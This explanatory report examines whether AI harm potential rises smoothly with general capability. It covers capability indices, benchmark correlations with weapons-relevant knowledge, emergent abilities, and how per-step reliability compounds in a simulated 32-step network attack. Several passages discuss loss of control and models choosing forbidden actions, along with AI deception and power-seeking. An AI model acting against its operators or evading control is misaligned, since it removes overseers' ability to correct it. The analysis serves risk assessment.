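# Does AI's Potential for Harm Rise Smoothly with General Capability?

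## What it means for harm to rise smoothly

An artificial intelligence (AI) model's general capability is how well it does across many unrelated tasks. Researchers usually estimate it from many test scores, and some combine the scores into a single number called a capability index. More capable models are more useful, but they could also do more damage, either because people use them to cause harm or because the models act against the people running them. Researchers disagree about how this potential for harm grows. It may rise steadily with general capability, or it may stay low for a long stretch and then jump, at a point that differs between kinds of harm.

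If harm rose steadily with general capability, and in the same way for every danger, a regulator could infer a new model's danger from its index score and set one limit. If harm rose in steps, two models a few points apart could differ enormously in one danger and hardly at all in another, so the regulator would have to test for each danger separately. Developers' safety frameworks already use test scores to trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) objects that such tests establish whether a capability exists, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

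### Misuse, loss of control and the senses of "harm"

Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The risk of misuse depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the system than with whatever they would otherwise have, such as the internet. A model that only repeats what a search engine could find in a minute gives an attacker almost no uplift, however well it scores on other tasks.

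Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily correct, but definitions differ on which cases count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies it whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The paper also describes an earlier scheme that grades cases by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. Loss of control can rise gradually on that scheme, but if only unrecoverable cases count, it looks like a sudden jump almost by definition.

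A model's propensity is how often it chooses a harmful or forbidden action when it could take one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for both the frequency of such choices and the reasons for them.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in one domain at which people judge that a risk changes in kind, or that stronger safeguards are needed. It can mark an abrupt change in the risk itself, or it can be a cutoff that people chose for a risk that rises smoothly, like a speed limit. OpenAI's framework has both types. Its "High" level, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), marks a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" level marks a qualitatively new route.

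"Harm" is slippery too. Harm potential is the damage a system could do or enable if somebody misused it or if it acted against its operators. Expected harm also takes account of how often people try and how often they succeed. For a single route to damage, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. AI's own contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all routes. Suppose that people make 100 attempts a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success does 10 units of harm. Expected harm is 10 units. A better model doubles the success rate, expected harm goes to 20, and AI has added 10. Now suppose that better policing deters 60 of the 100 attempts. Expected harm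 falls to 8 units, below where it started, although the model is exactly as dangerous a tool as before.

Harm that has already occurred is a third quantity, and it is hard to count. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. They also cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year in damage worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The true figure could double and still fall within that range.

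### Four possible curves

Someone who asks whether harm rises smoothly may be asking about any of three separate properties. The relation is monotonic if harm never falls as general capability rises. It is smooth if small changes in capability bring only small changes in harm. It is predictable if an observer could have forecast the next model's potential for harm before that model arrived.

Harm may rise steadily. A model that writes slightly more convincing fraudulent messages gets replies from slightly more of the people who receive them.

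Harm may rise steeply and still be continuous. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 50, and a class's marks follow a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 4. About 11% of the class pass. If every student gradually improves by ten marks, about 89% pass. A teacher who tested the class often enough along the way would see every pass rate in between.

Harm may rise in steps as capability increases. A lorry driver can keep piling the load higher without causing damage until it is too tall to fit under a bridge on the route.

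The potential for harm may also rise and then fall. A tool that finds flaws in software could help attackers most while it is mediocre, and defenders most once it is good enough to remove the flaws before release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, allows for this pattern. It does not assume that raising any one factor raises risk, and it accepts that greater capability may strengthen safeguards.

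The lorry's curve is monotonic but far from smooth, yet a driver who has read the clearance sign can predict it exactly. The flaw-finder's curve can be smooth without being monotonic. A smooth curve can also be useless for forecasting. One commenter on Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), an essay on why AI safety researchers disagree, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect abrupt change, also expect that somebody will be able to draw a continuous curve through it afterwards. They doubt that anyone can pick the right curve beforehand. Evidence about today's models is also a limited guide to more capable ones. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. They add that this rating does not constrain what would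 be plausible at higher capability.

Kulveit thinks the difference between a steep slope and a true step matters a great deal, because a slope has intermediate systems, such as models that attempt deception but are bad at it, and a step has none. Developers can watch for these systems with regular tests, learn from them, and slow down or stop. A commenter objected with a hypothetical system that trains from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress would be technically continuous, but that would help no one. Kulveit answered that developers choose how long to train and could halt partway, given sensible oversight. The commenter thought that even a year or two would be too short to solve the safety problems, and that competition would rule out a pause.

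The objector has a point, because a smooth rise in potential harm helps only if people use the time it gives them. If developers test once per release, they can't distinguish a steep rise between two releases from a sudden jump.

### The horizontal axis

Whether harm rises smoothly depends on what it is plotted against, which is usually calendar time. The Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero look like a sudden jump when plotted against time, but Kulveit notes that the jump is much less pronounced against the learning effort that went into them. Conversely, another commenter on the essay points out that if a system began to improve itself on fixed hardware, its power would rise vertically on a plot against computing power, even if it grew gradually from day to day.

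A capability index has no natural units, though it seems the obvious measure for a question about capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) compares two popular summaries of AI progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, progress looks like a shallow straight line. On the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, it looks exponential. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability, such as 50%. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on differently scaled axes. On METR's own tasks, every six points of raw score correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the time horizon grows exponentially when the score rises steadily.

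Treating capability as proportional to time horizon gives odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. On that assumption, this single upgrade would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. By the six-point rule, it is a gain of about eight points. The index is no more reliable for measuring the size of an advance. Epoch first scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150 because it had changed the scale, and Lewis argues that even the relative sizes of the gaps between models come from assumptions in the statistical model.

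When harm is plotted against capability, the shape of the curve depends on how capability is measured. Imagine five models with index scores of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and harm potentials of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Harm rises in a straight line against time horizon, but for the same models it doubles with every ten points on the index. The last ten points add 8 units, as much as the fourth model's total.

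A monotonic relation stays monotonic when the scale changes, provided both scales rank the models in the same order. A true step would also remain a step under any continuous stretching of the axis. But researchers can observe only the models that developers released, about 200 of them in the Epoch index, so they may miss a steep slope between one model and the next.

Single tests have the same problem. Lizka Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 mathematics problems. A 20-point gain means the model solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill needed for 60 similar problems. Vaintrob prefers measures with units of their own, such as uplift studies, and includes time horizons among them, though Lewis would not. Both prefer to argue about specifics rather than general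 capability. For cyber risk, Lewis suggests looking at incidents, insurance premiums and tests of attack skill. None of these measures is clean, but people at least care about how many incidents occur.

### From capability to harm

A high index score leads to harm through misuse only if several conditions hold. General capability has to bring skill in a particular domain, and that skill has to be enough to complete a whole task. The completed task has to give a person uplift, and the person has to turn that uplift into harm against targets that may be well or badly defended. Jackson and colleagues make this point when they call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves".

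Each link in the chain can have its own curve, and the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its links. Suppose one more point on the index raises skill in some domain by two points, and each point of skill lets a model finish three more tasks in every hundred. One more index point then lets the model finish six more tasks in every hundred. If people could already do those six tasks just as well without AI, the slope from tasks to uplift is zero, so the slope of the whole chain is also zero, however steep the earlier links are. A sudden jump in one link produces a jump at the end of the chain unless a later link is flat at that point. A link that slopes downward can make the whole curve slope downward.

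Loss of control works differently because it requires several conditions at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, also requires both capability and propensity, and it distinguishes loss of control from single unsanctioned acts in tests. A model poses no such risk if it never chooses a forbidden action, however capable it is, or if it often chooses one but has access to nothing. General capability most directly affects what a model is able to do. Operators decide what opportunity it has, and capability scores can't establish whether propensity rises, falls or stays the same as models improve.

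### Where researchers disagree

Some people expect steady growth, a view Kulveit traces to Paul Christiano's 2018 writing on how fast AI will advance. They think weaker versions of each danger will appear before the strong ones, so there will probably be more than one chance to get things right. They do not infer from this that AI is safe. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect critical points, because smooth inputs can have abrupt results, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Their main evidence is that human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains at three or four times the size, yet only humans have been to the moon. That is one case, and they concede that even if language and science were thresholds for humans, they need not be for AI, which had some of both from the start. They also say that nobody knows where the thresholds are, and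 that their larger argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on thresholds existing.

Other researchers reject the terms of that dispute. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that even humans are truly general and call artificial general intelligence a flawed concept. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a team that rates models on predefined ability scales, finds it inconsistent to credit language models with one to three underlying capabilities while also calling their performance jagged. If they are right, a graph of harm against general capability has no well-defined horizontal axis. That goes further than the evidence requires. Even Lewis, who criticises the index, grants that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number does summarise something.

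The remaining camp accepts that capability is real but thinks that society's bottlenecks matter more. On this view, how fast harm grows would depend on what attackers want, how well targets defend themselves and how much authority people hand to machines. Harm could therefore jump even when capability is growing slowly, or stay flat when it is growing fast. Lewis gives a harmless example of such a jump. AI agents changed how many programmers work, to the point that some no longer write code by hand, yet the time-horizon curve stayed on trend. One explanation Lewis considers is that earlier models were already good enough, and that the products and habits needed to use them took a while to catch up.

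## How closely dangerous skills follow general capability

If skill in dangerous fields rose in step with general capability, a regulator could treat a model's score on a general capability index as a warning sign. Knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security has mostly risen this way. But the relation is weaker among models of the same age, and it does not hold for AI tools that do only one scientific job.

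### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have taken only some of them, and some tests are far harder than others, so a plain average would flatter any model that took the easy ones. Examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and Epoch borrows their solution, a method called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

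expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the table of scores, without using release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

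Benchmarks differ in slope, which is how sharply scores rise with general capability. The WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. So even if every skill depended on a single measure of general capability, one skill could improve gradually while another improved quickly.

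*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method assumes that a single number governs every skill. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they assumed it for simplicity. The formula still works fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding test and several fell short on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that each company trains for different things.

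The index is also limited by its tests, which include almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore describes a separate cybersecurity version with 34 extra tests.

### One main dimension

Principal component analysis also summarizes a table of scores, but it doesn't assume that one number is enough. The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst first rescales every column to the same average and spread, so that no test counts for more just because its scores vary widely. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most across models. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance measures how much of the table one number can capture. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variance.

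With two tests, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between them. The share is 50% if the tests are uncorrelated and 90% if the correlation is 0.8. With ten uncorrelated tests it would be about 10%, so a 50% share is modest for two tests but large for a dozen.

Epoch AI finds that different benchmarks rank models in surprisingly similar orders. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics test is therefore nearly as good a guide to a model's coding score as another coding test would be.

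Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Most of the remaining components look like noise, though the second is a borderline case. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and apparently at mathematics. The post calls this component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The five highest-scoring models on it all come from Anthropic, and the five lowest all come from OpenAI.

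### The Safetywashing study

The work described so far does not involve dangerous skills. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) included them in *Safetywashing*, a study mainly about whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just capability. The models they tested are now old, but their method is simple and later researchers have built on it.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test's scores and extracted the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then weighted each model's results by that component to calculate its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85, and a small Qwen model got −7.56. They ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversed scales where needed so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability.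 They repeated the analysis with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it.

Ren and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They count such knowledge as unsafe, so their published correlations are negative. The table reverses the sign for those three rows, so a positive number there means that more capable models tend to answer more of the questions correctly.

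| What the test measured | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-relevant biology knowledge | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Weapons-relevant chemistry knowledge | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Attack-relevant cyber knowledge | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | −66.8% | −66.8% |
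| Resisting misuse attempts that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Resisting misuse attempts that an AI model wrote | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Resisting misuse attempts from automated search | −28.4% | −9.2% |

Dangerous knowledge followed the capabilities score at least as closely as the science test GPQA did, and GPQA was not one of the score's 12 inputs. For these models, knowing about hazards seems to have been just part of knowing more science.

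Resistance to misuse did not improve with capability. All three correlations are negative, but only one reaches the roughly 39% needed, with 26 models, to make chance an unlikely explanation. That is too little evidence to conclude that stronger models were easier to misuse, but they knew more and were no better at refusing, which is still a concern. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability, so a company could improve its safety scores simply by training a bigger model.

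There are two reasons to be cautious about the figures for dangerous knowledge. First, a multiple-choice test measures what a model knows, not whether it can complete a task. Second, the models in the sample range from half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters, and biology knowledge correlates even more strongly with training compute than with the capabilities score. The finding may therefore show little more than that big models know more than small ones.

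### Refusals in newer models

The finding about misuse has held up in later models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task a model completes. Across the 18 models in their main comparison, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, works out to about 0.1. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo had similar GPQA scores, 30% and 28%, but their safety scores were 0.89 and 0.35. The model with the highest GPQA score, o3-mini, scored 0.77 for safety.

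AgentHarm is a flawed measure here because a model can look safe by being too incompetent to finish the harmful task. This makes weak models look safer than they are and could hide some improvement in refusals among strong ones. But other studies found similar results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models choose to do, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. In chemistry, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that most models had middle to high capability and scored below 0.6 out of 1 for safety.

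Wang and colleagues also show how small samples can mislead. The correlation between two of their safety tests was −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18 models.

### Do the correlations survive among models of the same age?

The main objection to all these correlations is that AI models improve over time at nearly everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. By Epoch AI's count, the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate it rises 28 points in two years, enough under Epoch's formula to take a model from about 5% to about 95% on ARC-AGI. Almost any test would rank two models that far apart in the same order, even if it had little in common with the other tests. Epoch makes this point about its own figures.

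Pooling models from different years can make unrelated skills look strongly correlated. Suppose that chemistry and coding skill are unrelated among models of the same year, and that each has a standard deviation of 10 points within a year. Suppose also that both improve every year, so that the yearly averages have a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation across all the years will then be 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8.

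Researchers have tried to correct for this by subtracting the trend and analysing what remains. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests was still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard. The main factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the true drop could be zero or more than twice as large.

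Model size has an effect similar to that of release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such tables is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu's summary of that work, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Each correction shrinks the general dimension without eliminating it.

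A more direct check is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer finds an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.73 among seven from the following six months. For the reasoning models and others that came after, it is 0.43, but that figure is almost worthless because it is based on only four models. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) provides a better test for current systems, with 44 recent ones. For a pair of these systems, scores on other benchmarks correctly predict which will do better on a new benchmark 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

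Dangerous knowledge does not always follow general capability, as an example from late 2024 shows. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared four leading models on the chemistry questions from the weapons test. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Yet Ho and colleagues rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly above GPT-4o in general capability, at 1.81 or 1.97 depending on the version, against 1.77. A regulator who ranked the two by general capability would have wrongly expected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do better on the chemistry questions, where it scored at least 15 percentage points lower.

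Same-period comparisons can mislead too, by understating the link between dangerous skills and general capability. If models barely differ in capability, random noise in the tests accounts for more of the differences between their scores, and the correlation falls even when the link is real. Zhu also points out that the date trend includes real progress, so subtracting it removes some of what the tests are meant to measure.

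The objection matters less for forecasting than for comparing current models. The pooled correlation is suitable for predicting whether next year's models will answer questions about dangerous chemistry more accurately, because they will probably be better at everything else too. For deciding which of this month's models needs extra safeguards, the correlation among contemporaries is more relevant, but it is weaker, and testing the models directly on dangerous chemistry would be better.

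### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in models' scores. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are independent and each requires separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

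Benchmark scores look nearly the same whether one improvement raises them all or separate improvements raise each one. Suppose that with each release a developer raises mathematics, coding and biology scores by ten points each. Principal component analysis finds one large component either way, because it shows which scores move together but not why. Krakauer notes that psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence, where a general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. Some think this factor is a real mental capacity, and others think it is a statistical summary with no single cause.

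Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the Claude models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would hardly need such data if one ability determined performance on every task. That isn't decisive either, because specialised training might carry over well to other tasks.

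A cleaner test would be to find an unusual skill that no developer had trained for and see whether it still followed the main dimension, but outsiders don't know what developers trained for. The evidence is also skewed because benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention.

Neither explanation looks entirely right. Zhu predicted scores on benchmarks of paid professional work from scores on other benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation and a three-factor summary explained 81%, but the simple average did better with a different family of statistical methods. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* points to more structure that an average misses. It first predicted each system's accuracy from two general factors. Adding a language model's estimate of how the system would do then cut the squared error by 42%. Systems evidently have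 particular strengths that their general level doesn't capture, and someone who knows a little about the systems can guess those strengths.

The explanations lead to very different forecasts for dangerous skills. If the deep explanation is right, a model will pick up dangerous skills even when nobody trains it for them, and the index will give good warning of them. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data wouldn't help for long, since a capable enough model could work out much of it from the rest. If the contingent explanation is right, a dangerous skill will lag until somebody trains a model for it, and could then rise quickly while the index barely moves. Someone other than the original developer could do that training, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further.

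Safetywashing found that models' knowledge about weapons rose with their general capability, though developers presumably did not set out to teach it. This fits the deep explanation, but the contingent explanation could predict the same correlation, because questions about hazardous biology overlap with ordinary biology, which developers do want models to learn. The same is true of cyber skills, because finding flaws in software is also a legitimate job. The two explanations make different predictions only for a dangerous skill with no legitimate counterpart, and multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge are unlikely to measure one.

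### Where the link breaks

Biological design tools are the clearest case where general capability is the wrong thing to measure. Smith, Rose and colleagues' *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* describes AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" systems trained on biological data. Some predict the properties of proteins, and others design new ones. They are useful in medicine but can't write an essay or fix a computer program, so they would fail most of the index's benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A safety rule that applied only above a certain index score would therefore miss these tools.

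Specialised biological tools also pose a different kind of risk from language models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that language models mainly lower knowledge barriers, whereas specialised tools could make fundamentally new things possible. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls the specialised tools "a different threat surface" from language models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the two separately and judged that neither posed an immediate risk at the time, though it called the existing studies nascent and often speculative.

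Analysts have had to build separate scales for AI biological tools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research organisation RAND produced a Global Risk Index for them. *BioTIER* (2026) describes the index's criteria as a tool's capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity, which do not include general capability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* continues the work.

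*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an analysis that found no correlation between tools' misuse-relevant capabilities and how easy the tools were to obtain. According to the review, developers and policymakers have not yet agreed on which biological capabilities create the greatest risks, so even a specialised index has no agreed threshold for danger.

Training a general model for one field loosens the link less. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed a coding benchmark and found that the second component separated code specialists from general-purpose models. It accounted for only 3.8% of the variance, but it would correctly identify the specialist in 94% of randomly chosen pairs with one model of each type.

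Companies differ in the same way. Across 34 models from ten companies, released between 2024 and 2026, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 between coding and science scores, but how much one score rose with the other varied fivefold between companies. If a company can make its models especially strong at coding, it or somebody else could presumably do the same for a dangerous field. A broad index would hardly change, because in a plain average of 41 tests, a gain of 41 points on one test raises the average by one point.

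General and narrow models can also work together. *BioTIER* mentions a benchmark that tests how well language models use protein design tools. If language models become good enough to run specialist tools for people who could not run them alone, general capability will matter for these tools after all. Neither the language model's index score nor an assessment of the tool by itself would then measure what the two can do together.

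## How steady gains become sudden success on long tasks

A model that can answer questions about a dangerous subject may still be unable to complete long tasks in that subject, and serious harm often requires many actions in a row. A model can improve steadily at each action while its chance of completing all of them stays near zero, then climbs quickly. Researchers came to this problem through a debate about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow.

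### The argument over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples from earlier work. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters and much higher at that size. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

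Such thresholds can mislead experts. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training might be to blame. Google's larger PaLM model later passed because of its size, at 540 billion parameters, without the major design changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in ability come from the way tests are scored. An addition test usually gives a point only if every digit is right, so a model that improves from one correct digit in four to three still scores zero. When they counted the number of wrong tokens (small pieces of text) in GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, instead of the number of wrong answers, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also wrote more test questions, and small models that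 had seemed to score zero turned out to be slightly better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests with 39 preferred scoring rules. Two all-or-nothing rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under a rule that gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. The researchers also created jumps deliberately. Their image-processing networks improved smoothly, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when the scoring counted only images reproduced within a set margin of error.

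Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported the result as a reason to perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper says only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

The best reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained more than 30 models and compared each model's test scores with its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Scores improved from the start on eight of the 12 tests. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the two exam tests with continuous measures, and the threshold remained.

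Scores climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once models passed this threshold. Even so, a forecaster who had seen only the weaker models would have had no sign that scores would rise.

The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the score is continuous, the prompts are changed, and easy questions are separated from hard ones.

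### When every step has to succeed

The arithmetic behind the scoring argument applies to any long task. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model succeeds at each with probability p, and that one failure ruins the whole. The chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through all of them is

P = pⁿ

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated network attack with 32 steps, so n = 32 in this example. The table's last column gives the number of steps a model could complete half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p).

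| Success at each step | Average steps right out of 32 | Chance of completing all 32 | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.8 | 3.4% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 30.4 | 19.4% | 13.5 steps |
| 98% | 31.4 | 52.4% | 34.3 steps |
| 99% | 31.7 | 72.5% | 69.0 steps |

Between the first row and the third, the average number of correct steps rises by less than three, but the chance of finishing rises fifteenfold. The same gain in reliability also raises the chance of finishing by more when reliability is already high. Going from 90% to 91% at each step adds 1.5 percentage points to that chance, while going from 98% to 99% adds 20.

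Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the last column to argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% looks like a tiny improvement on a short test, but it doubles the length of the tasks the model can manage.

### A jump in the score or a jump in the consequences

AI researcher Andrew Ng infers from Schaeffer and colleagues' work that harmful uses of AI will grow gradually, leaving plenty of time to spot problems. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he compares all-or-nothing scoring to a combination lock. If a model has to get ten digits right, its success will seem to jump even though it is improving gradually at each digit.

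Suppose a safe opens only if a thief enters all ten digits of its code correctly. If the thief has an 80% chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, the safe opens about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it opens about 60% of the time. The owner loses money only if the safe opens, so a rise from 8 to 9.5 correct digits on average makes a loss more than five times as likely.

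On an arithmetic test, the researcher chooses whether to give partial credit, and a jump that disappears under another scoring rule is an artifact of the rule. But when harm requires a finished task, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, whatever rule the researcher prefers. Potential harm then rises as steeply as that score, though still continuously. Ng is right that there may be warning, but only if testers record how far models get on tasks they fail.

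Much harm can occur without every step of a long task succeeding. Each fraudulent message is a separate short task, so total losses can rise smoothly as messages improve. A half-finished attack may also do some damage. A person can also take over the steps that a model finds hard. If a skilled person did 16 of 32 steps perfectly, a model that is 90% reliable at each step would complete the rest 19% of the time, compared with 3.4% if it did all 32.

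Repeated attempts make success likely at a lower reliability per step than a single attempt would require. Suppose someone can make 20 independent attempts at the 32-step task and needs only one success. At 85% reliability per step, the chance of at least one success is 10%. At 90% it is 50%, and at 95% it is 99%. A business may need a model to succeed nearly every time before relying on it, so a model could become useful to a patient attacker well before it becomes useful to an ordinary customer for the same task. Retries help less when a failed attempt alerts the target or uses up something scarce.

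### How real tasks depart from the formula

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that success at one step is independent of success at another, and that no one can repair a mistake, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one can largely determine the overall success rate. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on each of 31 steps but only 20% on the last finishes about 15% of its attempts. Perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise that only to 20%.

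Successes also tend to cluster, which makes finishing more likely than the formula predicts. Suppose a model is certain to get every step right in half of its attempts and has a 90% chance at each step in the rest. Its average is 95% per step, for which the formula gives a 19% chance of completing 32 steps. The true chance is 52%, nearly all of it from the attempts where success is certain.

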